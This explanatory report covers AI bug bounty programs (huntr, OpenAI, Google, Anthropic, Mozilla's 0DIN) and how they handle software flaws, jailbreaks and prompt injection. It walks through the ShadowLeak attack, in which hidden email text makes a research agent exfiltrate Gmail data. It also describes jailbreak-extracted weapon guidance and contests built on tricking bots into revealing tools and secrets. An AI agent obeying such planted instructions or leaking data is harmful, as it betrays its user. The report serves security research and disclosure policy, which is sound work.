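# huntr and the AI bug bounties of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mozilla's 0DIN

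## What AI bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under published rules. Netscape launched the first in the mid-1990s to find errors in its web browser, according to Mozilla's *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility*. In 2002 the security company iDefense began paying for flaws in other companies' products, and TippingPoint's Zero Day Initiative did the same in 2005. OpenAI opened a bounty for AI systems in April 2023, and Google published reward criteria for flaws in its AI products that October.

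Many of the reports that AI bug bounties receive describe ordinary coding errors that developers can correct. But a language model can also do harm when its code works as intended, if someone finds a prompt that steers it into doing so. The organizations that run these bounties disagree about whether that counts as a bug and whether to pay for it.

### From report to publication

The organizer of a bounty first publishes rules for testing and a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* restrict testers to their own accounts. A researcher who finds a flaw within the scope reports it privately, with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. Reviewers then triage the report, which means checking whether it is valid, new and serious. Under Google's abuse rules, they weigh the impact of an attack against its probability,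 and the reward ranges from public credit with no money to $13,337. An issue that Google already knew about earns nothing. If a program adds bonuses or multipliers, the amount it sets for the finding before applying them is the base reward.

After triage, the product's owner fixes the flaw and pays the researcher, in either order. In open-source software, the fix comes from a maintainer, who looks after the project, often as a volunteer. A confirmed software flaw may also get a CVE, a public identifier for one known vulnerability, which lets users check whether their version has it. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately and publishes it only after a fix or an agreed time. Some bounties forbid publication even then. OpenAI's 2023 rules forbade researchers to publish what they had submitted, a condition that Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, called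 "shortsighted" in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*.

Few companies run every part of a bug bounty themselves. Platforms such as Bugcrowd and HackerOne host the rules, take in reports and handle payments, and their staff may do the first round of triage. OpenAI chose Bugcrowd to manage submissions and rewards in 2023. A day after the launch, Fortune (2023) counted 14 accepted reports, with an average payout of $1,287.50 and an average wait of about two hours for a decision. That pace would be hard to keep up now. By October 2026, large technology companies were complaining that a flood of poorly researched, AI-generated reports made real flaws harder to pick out (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*).

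Probing someone else's computer system without permission can break the law, so a bounty program also has to authorize the research. Organizers do this by publishing a safe harbor, a statement that they regard good-faith research as authorized and will not take legal action over it. HackerOne calls such a statement a necessary first step for any bounty program.

### Software flaws, hijacked assistants and jailbreaks

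A software flaw is an error in code or configuration that lets an attacker do something unauthorized and that a patch can fix. One type specific to AI is the model file vulnerability, a flaw in how a program stores or loads a saved model. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, which people share as a file. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can also contain instructions that the computer executes while loading the model. An attacker can therefore publish a file that looks like a useful model but runs the attacker's code on the machine of anyone who opens it. The attack does not depend on how the model answers questions. The maintainer of the loading software can make it refuse such instructions, which protects everyone who installs the new version from that flaw.

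A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its safeguards should block. In October 2025 the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was automated, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The jailbreak was universal, meaning that one method works across a whole set of forbidden questions. The person typing was a user of the model who had not broken into any system, and no other customer lost data or control of an account. Any harm would come later, to other people, if someone acted on the answers.

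Indirect prompt injection falls between these categories. An attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as an email or web page, to turn the system against its user. OpenAI calls this third-party prompt injection. The security firm Radware found a clear case in 2025 in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can search a user's Gmail inbox and write a report on it. In Radware's *ShadowLeak* attack, the attacker emails the victim commands written in tiny or white-on-white text. The victim doesn't notice them, but the agent reads and obeys them. It collects personal details from other messages, encodes them, adds them to a web address the attacker controls and opens that address, which sends the attacker the data. The victim doesn't have to click on anything, and security software on the victim's side cannot detect the theft because the agent runs on OpenAI's servers.

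ShadowLeak is an ordinary data theft in its result, with an attacker and a separate victim, but it works much more like a jailbreak. The attacker wrote sentences and the model followed them, because a language model receives its user's request and the text of a stranger's email as one stream of words and can't reliably tell which has authority. A developer can put conventional software around the model, such as a check before it opens an unfamiliar address. This blocks one way of getting data out, but the model remains just as likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

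Even so, the case went through the normal bounty process. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Patches 'ShadowLeak' Flaw That Let ChatGPT's Deep Research Exfiltrate Gmail Data*, Radware reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it as resolved on September 3, before it was made public.

Bounty organizers mostly classify reports by the damage rather than its cause. Google's 2023 criteria accepted a prompt injection that invisibly changes a victim's account, but rejected a jailbreak in the tester's own session. When OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, it accepted attacks in which planted text hijacks a victim's agent, provided the hijacking works at least half the time. Few people would set a minimum success rate for a conventional software bug such as a faulty file loader. OpenAI also reserved the right to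 move reports between its safety and security programs, so it does not expect to know in advance which team a finding belongs to.

### Why jailbreaks fit disclosure rules poorly

Coordinated disclosure developed around software, where someone owns the faulty code and can issue a patch. The flaw needs to stay secret only until users have the patch. After that, publishing it does attackers little good and teaches other programmers something. Hundreds of products may contain the same faulty library, but they can usually all take the repair from one project. Coordinators help with more complicated cases. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has brokered fixes among affected vendors since 1988.

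When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, it offered no reward for reports of model safety issues. It wrote on its Bugcrowd page that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research, so it asked people to report them through a separate form.

Google makes a related distinction between vulnerabilities and abuse risks. A vulnerability is a loophole that requires a fix. An abuse risk is a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way, and removing the feature is often the wrong answer. Google's example is a social network that lets people upload their contacts to see which friends have joined. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer can use the feature to build a huge database of users, so the remedy is a quota. Chatbots are similar, because the skill that lets a model explain chemistry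 to a student is the one a jailbreaker wants. But this distinction alone can't justify excluding jailbreaks, because Google pays for abuse risks. Google excludes them because it considers a reward program the wrong format for problems with a model's content, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

A developer can respond to a jailbreak by training the model to refuse that attack, or by adding a classifier, a second AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. Attackers can then look for a variation that gets past the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave nevertheless dispute Google's claim that repairs need long-term effort, saying that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Gleave knows the subject well because he runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several large developers,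 but he and Barton-Cooper also want companies to accept more reports. A draft severity scale for cyberattack-related jailbreaks that Anthropic published in 2026 allows graders to raise a jailbreak's score if it has no near-term mitigation, which implies that some jailbreaks can be fixed quickly and others cannot. OpenAI's public programs still exclude jailbreaks, but the company now periodically pays for them in private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons.

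The number of companies involved is probably the harder problem. CERT/CC's note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) describes two techniques that worked across the industry. The Hacker News (2025) listed ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral among the services affected. There was no shared library for one party to patch, so each company had to change its own safeguards on its own schedule. If a researcher publishes once the first company has fixed the problem, customers of all the others are exposed. Waiting for every company lets the slowest one decide when the public finds out. Models that anyone can download are a further difficulty because nobody can recall the copies. A researcher who has signed a nondisclosure agreement with one developer also may not be free to warn another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find the agreements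 for OpenAI's and Anthropic's jailbreak bounties unclear on this point.

Organizations that have written disclosure rules for models differ on which flaws get a publication deadline. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the nonprofit AI evaluator adopted in August 2026, treats universal jailbreaks like conventional security vulnerabilities. Transluce tells the developer first and will generally publish within 60 days. It handles behavioral flaws such as sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its user, case by case. Mozilla's bounty program, 0DIN, sets a deadline only for flaws in applications, where a vendor that responds gets up to 120 days. It publishes flaws in the models themselves, including jailbreaks, when it judges that they no longer materially affect mainstream models, so a universal jailbreak could stay private indefinitely.

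### Proposals for shared reporting

Cattell and Ghosh (2024) proposed replacing vulnerability disclosure in machine learning with "coordinated flaw disclosure". Their framework would also cover problems such as bias, which often fall outside the accepted definition of a vulnerability, and would add an adjudication process to decide which reports are valid. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) developed the idea much further. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre and colleagues argue that companies have relied on their own staff and approved contractors, who miss much of what goes wrong once millions of people use a model. Outsiders who find flaws tend either to email the developer and hear nothing or to post the flaw on social media, and neither ensures a repair.

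They recommended a standard report form with rules of good conduct, so that recipients can reproduce and rank the reports. They also asked companies to protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans, because testing for forbidden output usually breaks a model's terms of use. Their most ambitious recommendation was a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would share reports of flaws among companies and keep a public record of what developers did about them. They proposed it because a flaw in one system often exists in others with similar training data or design.

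Legal protection for outside testers has advanced mostly on paper. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered them comprehensive protection. The US Justice Department had said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. In January 2026, HackerOne published a safe harbor written for AI. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue, to waive some restrictive terms of service and to support researchers if third parties pursue claims against them. Adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a researcher testing one jailbreak on five companies' models is fully covered only if all five have adopted it.

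*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a software version of the report form. It asks for as few as six pieces of information and prepares a single report for all the developers, coordinators and databases that the flaw concerns. When it launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Three U.S. House members introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) on June 18, 2026. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set up a voluntary reporting program and, according to the House Science Committee, would support a national database of flaws.

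The coordination center is still mostly an aspiration; Barton-Cooper and Gleave were calling for a similar clearinghouse in August 2026. Such a center would need strong security because it would hold working attacks on many companies' models.

### Five programs

AI bug bounties have no common system, so the flaws a researcher can sell depend on the buyer. huntr, which Palo Alto Networks has owned since 2025, became known for paying for flaws in open-source machine-learning software, but it stopped taking those reports on June 30, 2026 and switched to hacking challenges. OpenAI pays for flaws in its own products through separate security and safety bounties. Google also pays for flaws in its own AI products, but handles jailbreaks through in-product feedback instead. Anthropic pays for conventional security flaws and pays selected researchers for universal jailbreaks of its safeguards. Mozilla's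 0DIN buys jailbreaks and other flaws in many companies' models.

Mozilla's 0DIN pays for reports of flaws in other companies' models, while the OpenAI and Google programs cover their own products. 0DIN's *Program Scope* names models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, and none from Mozilla. Like iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative before it, 0DIN itself pays the researcher, then tries to contact the company whose model has the flaw.

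## huntr: from open-source libraries to hacking challenges

huntr began as a bounty for open-source software of every kind. Adam Nygate founded it in 2020 as huntr.dev, and by 2022 it was the world's fifth-largest issuer of CVEs, according to Protect AI, a Seattle company that sold security tools for machine learning. Protect AI bought the platform in August 2023 and narrowed it to software that AI systems depend on. Palo Alto Networks, a large cybersecurity company, later bought Protect AI and has owned huntr since July 2025. Nygate now works there as a product manager. Palo Alto Networks' *Adam Nygate*, a staff profile, lists Hugging Face, LlamaIndex and LangChain among the open-source communities that chose huntr as a security partner.

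### Why Protect AI paid for other people's bugs

Protect AI paid for reports of flaws in open-source libraries that it didn't own but that almost everyone who built AI systems relied on. When it announced its purchase of huntr, it cited an estimate by the software company Synopsys that nearly 80% of the code in data and AI projects relied on open-source components. Protect AI's researchers had found a critical flaw in MLflow, a widely used system for managing machine-learning work, that could give an attacker full access to a company's cloud account. Few security researchers knew enough about machine learning to look for such problems, and the volunteers who maintain many of these projects could hardly pay them to learn.

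The reports were also useful to a company that sold defenses. In a 2023 FAQ, huntr said it would turn the most important findings into tools for testing other systems. After the second sale, it was more direct about the commercial purpose, saying it would help strengthen the defenses in Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' AI security product.

Protect AI opened with a $50,000 contest on Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running and training models. huntr still accepted conventional software flaws if they affected AI systems, but it offered up to ten times the usual bounty for flaws that let an attacker read or change a model or its training data. It stopped supporting projects not on its new list of AI software, so their maintainers had to find another way to receive reports. Maintainers of AI libraries would have to do the same three years later.

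### How a report moved through the old process

Suppose a researcher found that a visitor could read private files from a server running one of the listed libraries. huntr's *Participation Guidelines* required the researcher to demonstrate the flaw on a self-hosted copy, because huntr rejected attacks on live websites. The researcher submitted the report through a form, with a working proof and an exact description of the setup. Only the researcher, huntr's administrators and the maintainers they contacted could see the report.

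huntr then invited the maintainer to confirm or reject the flaw. If the maintainer didn't respond, huntr's staff ruled on the report themselves within a 45-day window. For a valid report, huntr paid the researcher and assigned a CVE where one was appropriate. The maintainer would normally write the patch, and huntr paid a second bounty to whoever fixed the flaw. The report and its CVE joined the queue for publication 90 days after submission, although maintainers could ask for more time.

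huntr tried to protect maintainers from trivial reports. It usually respected their wishes if they thought a flaw too minor for a CVE, but reserved the right to overrule them when many users were at serious risk. If a maintainer took no part, huntr gave reports without a clear real-world impact an "informative" label. A library that merely opened pickle files on the user's own computer generally fell into this group. One that let strangers upload pickle files over a network did not.

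huntr's bounties were modest. In May 2026, it listed $1,500 for flaws in well-known libraries such as Transformers, PyTorch and scikit-learn, $1,200 for Jupyter and $500 for smolagents, a small library for building agents. Many other entries, including LangChain and vLLM, showed no amount. The listed amounts were maximums. In June, the first page of huntr's submission form, *Select your report type*, offered "up to" $1,500 for an open-source repository.

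huntr paid more for model file vulnerabilities, which it handled in a separate program. Its May list had 56 file formats. Seven of them, including GGUF, ONNX and SafeTensors, carried $4,000, and the rest carried $1,500. The submission form still advertised a maximum of $3,000 a month later, so huntr's own pages disagreed about the top reward. huntr's *New top bounty*, which introduced the program, also gave $3,000 as the limit, with $1,500 for pickle files, whose ability to run code was already well known. Besides faulty loading, it covered backdoors, meaning malicious behavior that someone has hidden in the model itself.

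huntr aimed to review reports of model file vulnerabilities within the same 45 days, but it called the program a beta and would not confirm whether a finding would get a CVE or when it would become public. Researchers therefore could not be sure that the 90-day publication rule in the guidelines would apply to their reports.

A flaw in Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, shows why these files attracted the higher rewards. According to Palo Alto Networks, which rated the flaw critical, the huntr researcher Mevlüt Akçam discovered that a malformed Keras model file could run an attacker's code as soon as someone loaded it. The flaw became public as CVE-2025-1550, an identifier that Google filed. By May 2026, huntr was offering $4,000 for flaws in Keras's native format and $1,500 for flaws in the library itself.

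### Half the rated AI flaws stayed unfixed

The best data on huntr's results come from Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, a poster at an IEEE security conference. They collected 6,427 huntr reports. The reports on AI projects ran from the end of September 2023 to February 2025, and those on other software came from the preceding two years.

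Most of the AI flaws were serious, with 48.6% rated high severity and 23.6% critical. In the US government's National Vulnerability Database, those two ratings together made up only 24.6% of entries in 2022. The bounty itself probably explains part of the gap, since huntr discouraged minor reports and researchers look for flaws that pay. The two most common types of flaw are familiar from ordinary web applications. Path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the folder a program is supposed to use, accounted for 11.3% of the flaws, and faulty access control for 7.6%.

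Ayala and Garcia found that 49.5% of the AI flaws with a severity rating remained unfixed after disclosure, while developers had fixed 99.7% of the flaws in other software. They take this as a sign that AI flaws are harder to patch, but a change in huntr's publishing habits may explain much of the difference. In its 2023 FAQ, huntr said it aimed to eventually be able to publish reports when a maintainer was uncooperative or didn't answer. If it had rarely published such reports before then, most unfixed flaws in non-AI software would be missing from the sample, and the 99.7% figure would greatly overstate how often developers fix them.

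Even without the comparison, the figure for AI software is worrying, because it means that about half of these flaws became public with no patch available, when attackers could read about them as easily as users could. The National Vulnerability Database also lacked 44.4% of the CVEs for AI flaws in the sample, partly because its operator had fallen behind in processing new entries in 2024. Security tools that take their alerts from the database would have missed these flaws, leaving many users without a warning.

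Ayala and Garcia also found an average review time of 85.7 days, nearly twice huntr's 45-day window. But they calculated this from submission and disclosure dates, so it may partly reflect the 90-day wait for publication rather than how long reviewers took.

### The end of open-source reports

huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source software on June 30, 2026 and locked all existing ones on July 31. In its FAQ on the change, huntr promised to help process as many as possible in the month between. It would keep the remainder private and pay no bounties for them, so a researcher with a valid report could lose the money simply because nobody had reached it in time. Researchers and maintainers could retrieve their old reports until August 30, and huntr did not guarantee access after the end of October. A maintainer who missed those dates could lose the details of a flaw that was still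 in the code.

huntr said that a major reason for the change was to relieve maintainers of the burden of triage. If it ran contests on systems of its own, it could decide for itself which attacks had worked. huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, the post that announced the new format, added complaints from the researchers' side, such as long waits, duplicate reports and arguments over severity scores. huntr did not blame AI-written reports in either place.

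As of August, huntr was still accepting model file reports but planned to turn the program into a challenge eventually. In June, it had promised ample notice of any change and said it would process every pending report before the conversion. By August, it had removed both promises from the FAQ and said only that the program was "staying put" while it saw how the launch went.

### AI-written reports and Google's pause

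By June 2026, the Apache Software Foundation was already refusing reports from huntr. The foundation oversees many open-source projects, including Spark and Airflow, which were both on huntr's bounty list. Its security team wrote in *huntr.com discontinued* that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded", perhaps because other bounties had closed or language models had spread. Most of the reports the team received from any source now involved AI help, but it found the ones from huntr especially "sloppy". It also complained that huntr had no good software interface for managing reports and had not responded when notified of the decision.

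Apache's account makes it likely that AI-written reports added to the triage burden huntr described. Bounties are particularly exposed to such reports because someone with a language model can produce dozens of plausible ones with almost no effort and needs only one to succeed, while a maintainer has to read them all. But Apache could speak only for its own projects, and the slow reviews that Ayala and Garcia measured came before AI-written reports were at their worst.

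Google did blame automated reports when it restricted its own open-source bounty. The program dates from August 2022 and covers software that Google releases, such as the Go programming language and the Angular web framework. Rewards range from $100 to $31,337, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). In March 2026, CSO Online (2026) reported that Google would require stronger proof for some tiers of projects, such as a patch that the project had already accepted. On October 1, Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through the program, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid".

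The pause is narrower than some headlines suggested. Markovic (2026) notes in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the pause does not affect reports sent before October 1, and that Google may still accept some flaws through its bounty for cloud products. Reports about the supply chain, the systems Google uses to build and distribute the code, also remain eligible. Google's bounty for AI products is a separate program. The company has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Meanwhile, it points researchers to a scheme that pays for security improvements to open-source code. The scheme asks researchers to contribute work to the project, which is harder to fake than a description of a flaw.

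Other organizations have tried to slow the flow of reports without closing their bounty programs. GitHub now expects researchers to check AI-assisted findings before submitting them and to include a working demonstration (Help Net Security, 2026, *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*). In July it went further and split its bounty into public and private schemes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In June, Apple began limiting how many reports each researcher can have open at once. Researchers who reach the limit reportedly wait 30 days before they can file again (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*). These measures also burden careful researchers. Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security company Assetnote, told Help Net Security that organizations were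 taking far longer to review legitimate reports.

AI tools that find real flaws can overload volunteer maintainers just as surely as tools that invent them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, wrote on daniel.haxx.se that long, detailed submissions took up almost all of his working days. For each one he had to verify the claim, assess its importance, write a patch, trace when the flaw had entered the code and draft an advisory. Most of that work arises only when a report is correct. A large company can hire more reviewers or spend more on rewards. SecurityWeek reported that Google expected its total bounty payments to rise in 2026, from a record $17.1 million the year before, even though it might pay less for individual bugs. It also reported that the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards flaws in widely used open-source software, had stopped taking new reports because of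 the influx of AI-assisted research.

### Hacking challenges

huntr's new format avoids this burden by doing away with the report. The first challenge opened on June 12, 2026. Contestants type messages to an AI agent that huntr has built and isolated from any real business, and try to make it break a rule. Software detects most successes automatically, and staff check an attempt only if a contestant asks. huntr requires contestants to type every attack by hand and bans anyone who uses bots, scripts or scanners.

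The target in huntr's *Hack AskNova*, which closed on July 12, 2026, was a stock-trading assistant. One task gave the contestant $900 in cash and a stock priced at $270. The assistant was supposed to refuse any purchase worth more than twice the cash balance, which set the limit at six shares. The other tasks were to sell shares that the contestant didn't own and to obtain another customer's trading history.

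The prizes totaled $15,000. huntr paid $1,500 to the first person to complete each task, and gave further prizes to the ten contestants with the shortest winning prompts and the three who finished all the tasks soonest. It measured length in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Anyone who came first in everything could have won $10,000. A contestant whose attack worked could still win nothing if it came too late or was too long. Under the old program, a researcher's bounty did not depend on outranking people who had found other flaws.

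huntr's *Spill the Toolbox* (2026), a warm-up for the Black Hat security conference, ended on August 7 and paid no money. Contestants had to make a fashion retailer's support bot reveal the names and inputs of its seven internal tools. huntr reused that task in *Inside Job* (2026), another $15,000 challenge, which ended on September 14. In that challenge, contestants also had to get an office assistant to name ten finance tools and a documentation assistant to reveal a secret.

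huntr spread the money more widely this time. It paid the top five for the shortest prompt on each task and the top 30 on a separate points board, where a task was worth less as more people solved it. The most one person could win fell to $3,400. The points board also gave contestants a reason to attempt what others found difficult, which is more useful to a defender than another way to shorten a known attack.

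Unlike the old bounty, these contests give nobody outside huntr anything to patch. A successful prompt shows that one simulated agent had a weakness, which may or may not exist in a product that people use. Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI agents, receives a record of every message contestants send and can learn from both successful and failed attempts.

### What contributors sign away

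Under huntr's *Participation Terms*, contributors assign all their intellectual property rights in a submission to Palo Alto Networks, worldwide and permanently. The assignment covers any code they wrote to fix the flaw. The company may sell the work, build it into products or share it with anyone. Contributors keep the right to use their work for non-commercial research and education, but they promise not to disclose it to any third party.

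That promise leaves contributors little use for the research right. A researcher could study the attack further in private but would need the company's permission to put it in a paper, present it at a conference or show it to students. Another clause gives huntr exclusivity for a period set by each challenge's rules and allows contributors to post elsewhere with written approval. But the ban on disclosure has no end date, so a cautious researcher would ask for approval even after that period had expired. Anyone who posts a submission without approval forfeits the prize and may lose their account.

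Secrecy makes some sense while a challenge is running, because a published prompt would give rivals the answer, but it is harder to justify for model files. The terms apply to everyone who contributes to huntr. As worded, they would bar someone who reported a dangerous flaw in how a library loads models from warning its maintainer. Palo Alto Networks says it may pass submissions to maintainers for review but does not commit to doing so. Under the old process for libraries, huntr invited the maintainer to respond at the start and normally published the report after 90 days.

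huntr used to pay maintainers for fixing flaws in their own projects. Under its current terms, contributors are not entitled to prizes for work on software they created or maintain.

### Where library reports go now

huntr advised maintainers to move to services such as GitHub Security Advisories, through which researchers can report flaws to a project privately. For Spark, Airflow and its other projects, the Apache Software Foundation asks researchers to write to its own security contacts, as Apache Software Foundation's *Reporting security issues in ASF code* explains. It pays nothing. In May 2026, a researcher could have earned up to $1,500 through huntr for a flaw in Spark.

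Well-staffed projects may prefer this arrangement, because people who expect no money have less reason to send them junk reports. Smaller projects are more of a concern, because when a volunteer maintainer didn't answer, huntr could judge the report, issue a CVE and set a publication date. A researcher who writes to an inactive project now has to find someone else to do those things, or decide alone when to warn its users.

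## OpenAI and Google: flaws in their own products

huntr depended on volunteers to repair the libraries it paid people to test. OpenAI and Google run bounties on products they own, so the company that accepts a report can usually fix the flaw as well.

OpenAI divides its bounties by type of harm. A security bounty covers conventional software flaws, a public safety bounty covers abuse of its AI products, and a private biology bounty pays for universal jailbreaks.

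### OpenAI's security bounty

OpenAI opened its security bounty on Bugcrowd in 2023 with a maximum reward of $20,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. It raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025, but only for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025).

In November 2026 OpenAI kept that maximum and raised the rewards below it. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The core products include ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API Platform, through which other companies use OpenAI's models. An exceptional critical finding can still earn $100,000, and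 bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

OpenAI multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report and adds a loyalty bonus that grows over five tiers, so a newcomer is unlikely to reach the full $172,000. It also sets aside money for short campaigns on newly launched features. The quality multiplier rewards a reliable demonstration of the attack, which helps engineers isolate the bug and see when someone could exploit it. OpenAI's engineers already use the company's own models to find flaws, reproduce them and test fixes, in an effort called Defense Factory, so an outsider's unproven suspicion adds little.

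Most payments are far below these maximums. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that in spring 2026, Bugcrowd's page for the security bounty showed 417 rewarded flaws and an average payout of $590.95 over the previous three months. That was less than half the average on the day after the 2023 launch, even though the maximum had since grown fivefold. Researchers may have found the worst flaws early, or more people may now be reporting small ones. If most rewarded flaws are small, the November increase will barely raise the average, because it applied to flaws of medium severity and above.

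### The public safety bounty

OpenAI's safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, pays up to $7,500. It covers attacks in which planted text hijacks someone's agent, agents that carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and other agent behavior that could plausibly cause material harm. Researchers may also test connections made through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside services such as email and databases, as long as they follow those services' terms.

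Some of the accepted flaws harm OpenAI more than its users. OpenAI pays for reports of model outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and of ways to evade account bans or controls against automated use. Flaws that give someone access to data or features beyond their permissions belong in the security bounty instead.

Jailbreaks are out of scope, including those that only make a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find. OpenAI may still pay for an unlisted flaw if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That condition resembles the company's 2023 objection to safety reports.

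The requirement that a hijacking work at least half the time is harder to defend. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this threshold far too high, because a rare failure can still do serious damage. Planted text is easy to send in bulk. If an attacker emails the same hidden instruction to 10,000 people and it works on 1% of their agents, the attacker hijacks 100 of them. OpenAI needs some evidence of reliability, since a language model can respond differently to the same input and a reviewer may fail to reproduce a real attack. But a researcher could supply it by running the attack many times and reporting how often it worked.

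According to the same post, OpenAI's Bugcrowd rules allow rewards for partial or probabilistic attacks with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. A researcher whose attack works 10% of the time may therefore get a reward, despite the stricter wording of the launch announcement.

The bounty has paid very little. By Quinn's count, its first two rewards averaged $500. According to the later forum post, six reports had been rewarded and the recent average was $250, the program's minimum. The post's most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but it adds that few people may know about the bounty, or that OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without a public record of accepted and rejected reports. OpenAI can also move reports to the security bounty, so these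 figures may leave out some of the most serious agent attacks.

### The private biology bounty

OpenAI's largest advertised reward for a jailbreak is in a program that researchers have to apply to join. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April and had participants test GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex. They had to find one prompt that made the model answer all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The first person to succeed would receive $25,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success.

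This design makes a jailbreak much easier to judge than an open-ended complaint about a model's answers. OpenAI chooses the questions and the product in advance, so its reviewers can enter the submitted prompt and check the results. The same prompt must also work on all five questions, which rules out tricks that work on only one.

In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program ongoing and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. OpenAI said the program covers its frontier models "starting with GPT-5.6 and going forward", which would allow it to add GPT-6 models. But it did not name them, and it promised to tell participants about later changes in scope, so it is unclear from the July terms whether the bounty now covers GPT-6.

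OpenAI pays more for a successful biology jailbreak than for most critical flaws in ChatGPT, which earn a base reward of at most $30,000 unless OpenAI considers them exceptional. Participants in the biology program sign a nondisclosure agreement, which in the April terms covered every prompt, model response, finding and communication.

### The Hacktron case

In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron got into OpenAI employees' accounts through a website that OpenAI had excluded from its security bounty. The site was OpenAI's help forum, which another company, Discourse, hosts using its own software. People could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, *Hacking OpenAI*, 2026). The researchers suspected that anyone who controlled the forum could use that connection to reach other OpenAI services.

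They considered Discourse's own code a difficult target, so they examined an open-source library it used to process uploaded images. With help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, they found that the forum's copy lacked some security fixes, which let them take control of the forum. An error in OpenAI's sign-in system then let them take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who logged in to the forum, including OpenAI employees. Some employees had connected their accounts to the company's private code.

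The researchers reported the problem through Bugcrowd on July 25. Later that day they used an employee's Codex account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code. This proved they had access without exposing anything sensitive, and they then stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix on its side about 14 hours after the original report. The researchers reported the forum flaw separately to Discourse, which had a fix ready two days later and published an advisory the day after that.

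OpenAI paid them $6,500 on September 1. It said that its rules explicitly excluded testing the forum and that the award was for the flaw on OpenAI's side, "not the actions against Discourse". The attack had reached the company's internal code, but the payment, about 11 times the spring average, was far below the $100,000 maximum. It came too early for the November increase, because OpenAI topped up only bounties awarded in the preceding 30 days.

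OpenAI had a good reason for the exclusion, since it could not permit attacks on another company's servers. But its own error became dangerous through the forum, which the rules told researchers to leave alone and which a criminal would have had no reason to avoid. A researcher who obeyed the rules could have reported a weakness in the sign-in system but would have struggled to demonstrate the damage, which is what bounties pay for.

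Google sets a similar boundary. In a February 2025 version of the general rules for its Vulnerability Reward Program, Google warns that some Google-branded sites belong to vendors or partners. It says it cannot authorize tests of those sites and will not reward them. If Google controls the connection to an outside system but not the system itself, the standard reward is $100 to $500. A flaw in Google's own sign-in service could earn far more, so the payment for a case like Hacktron's would depend on which part of the attack the reviewers considered Google's.

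### Google's reward table

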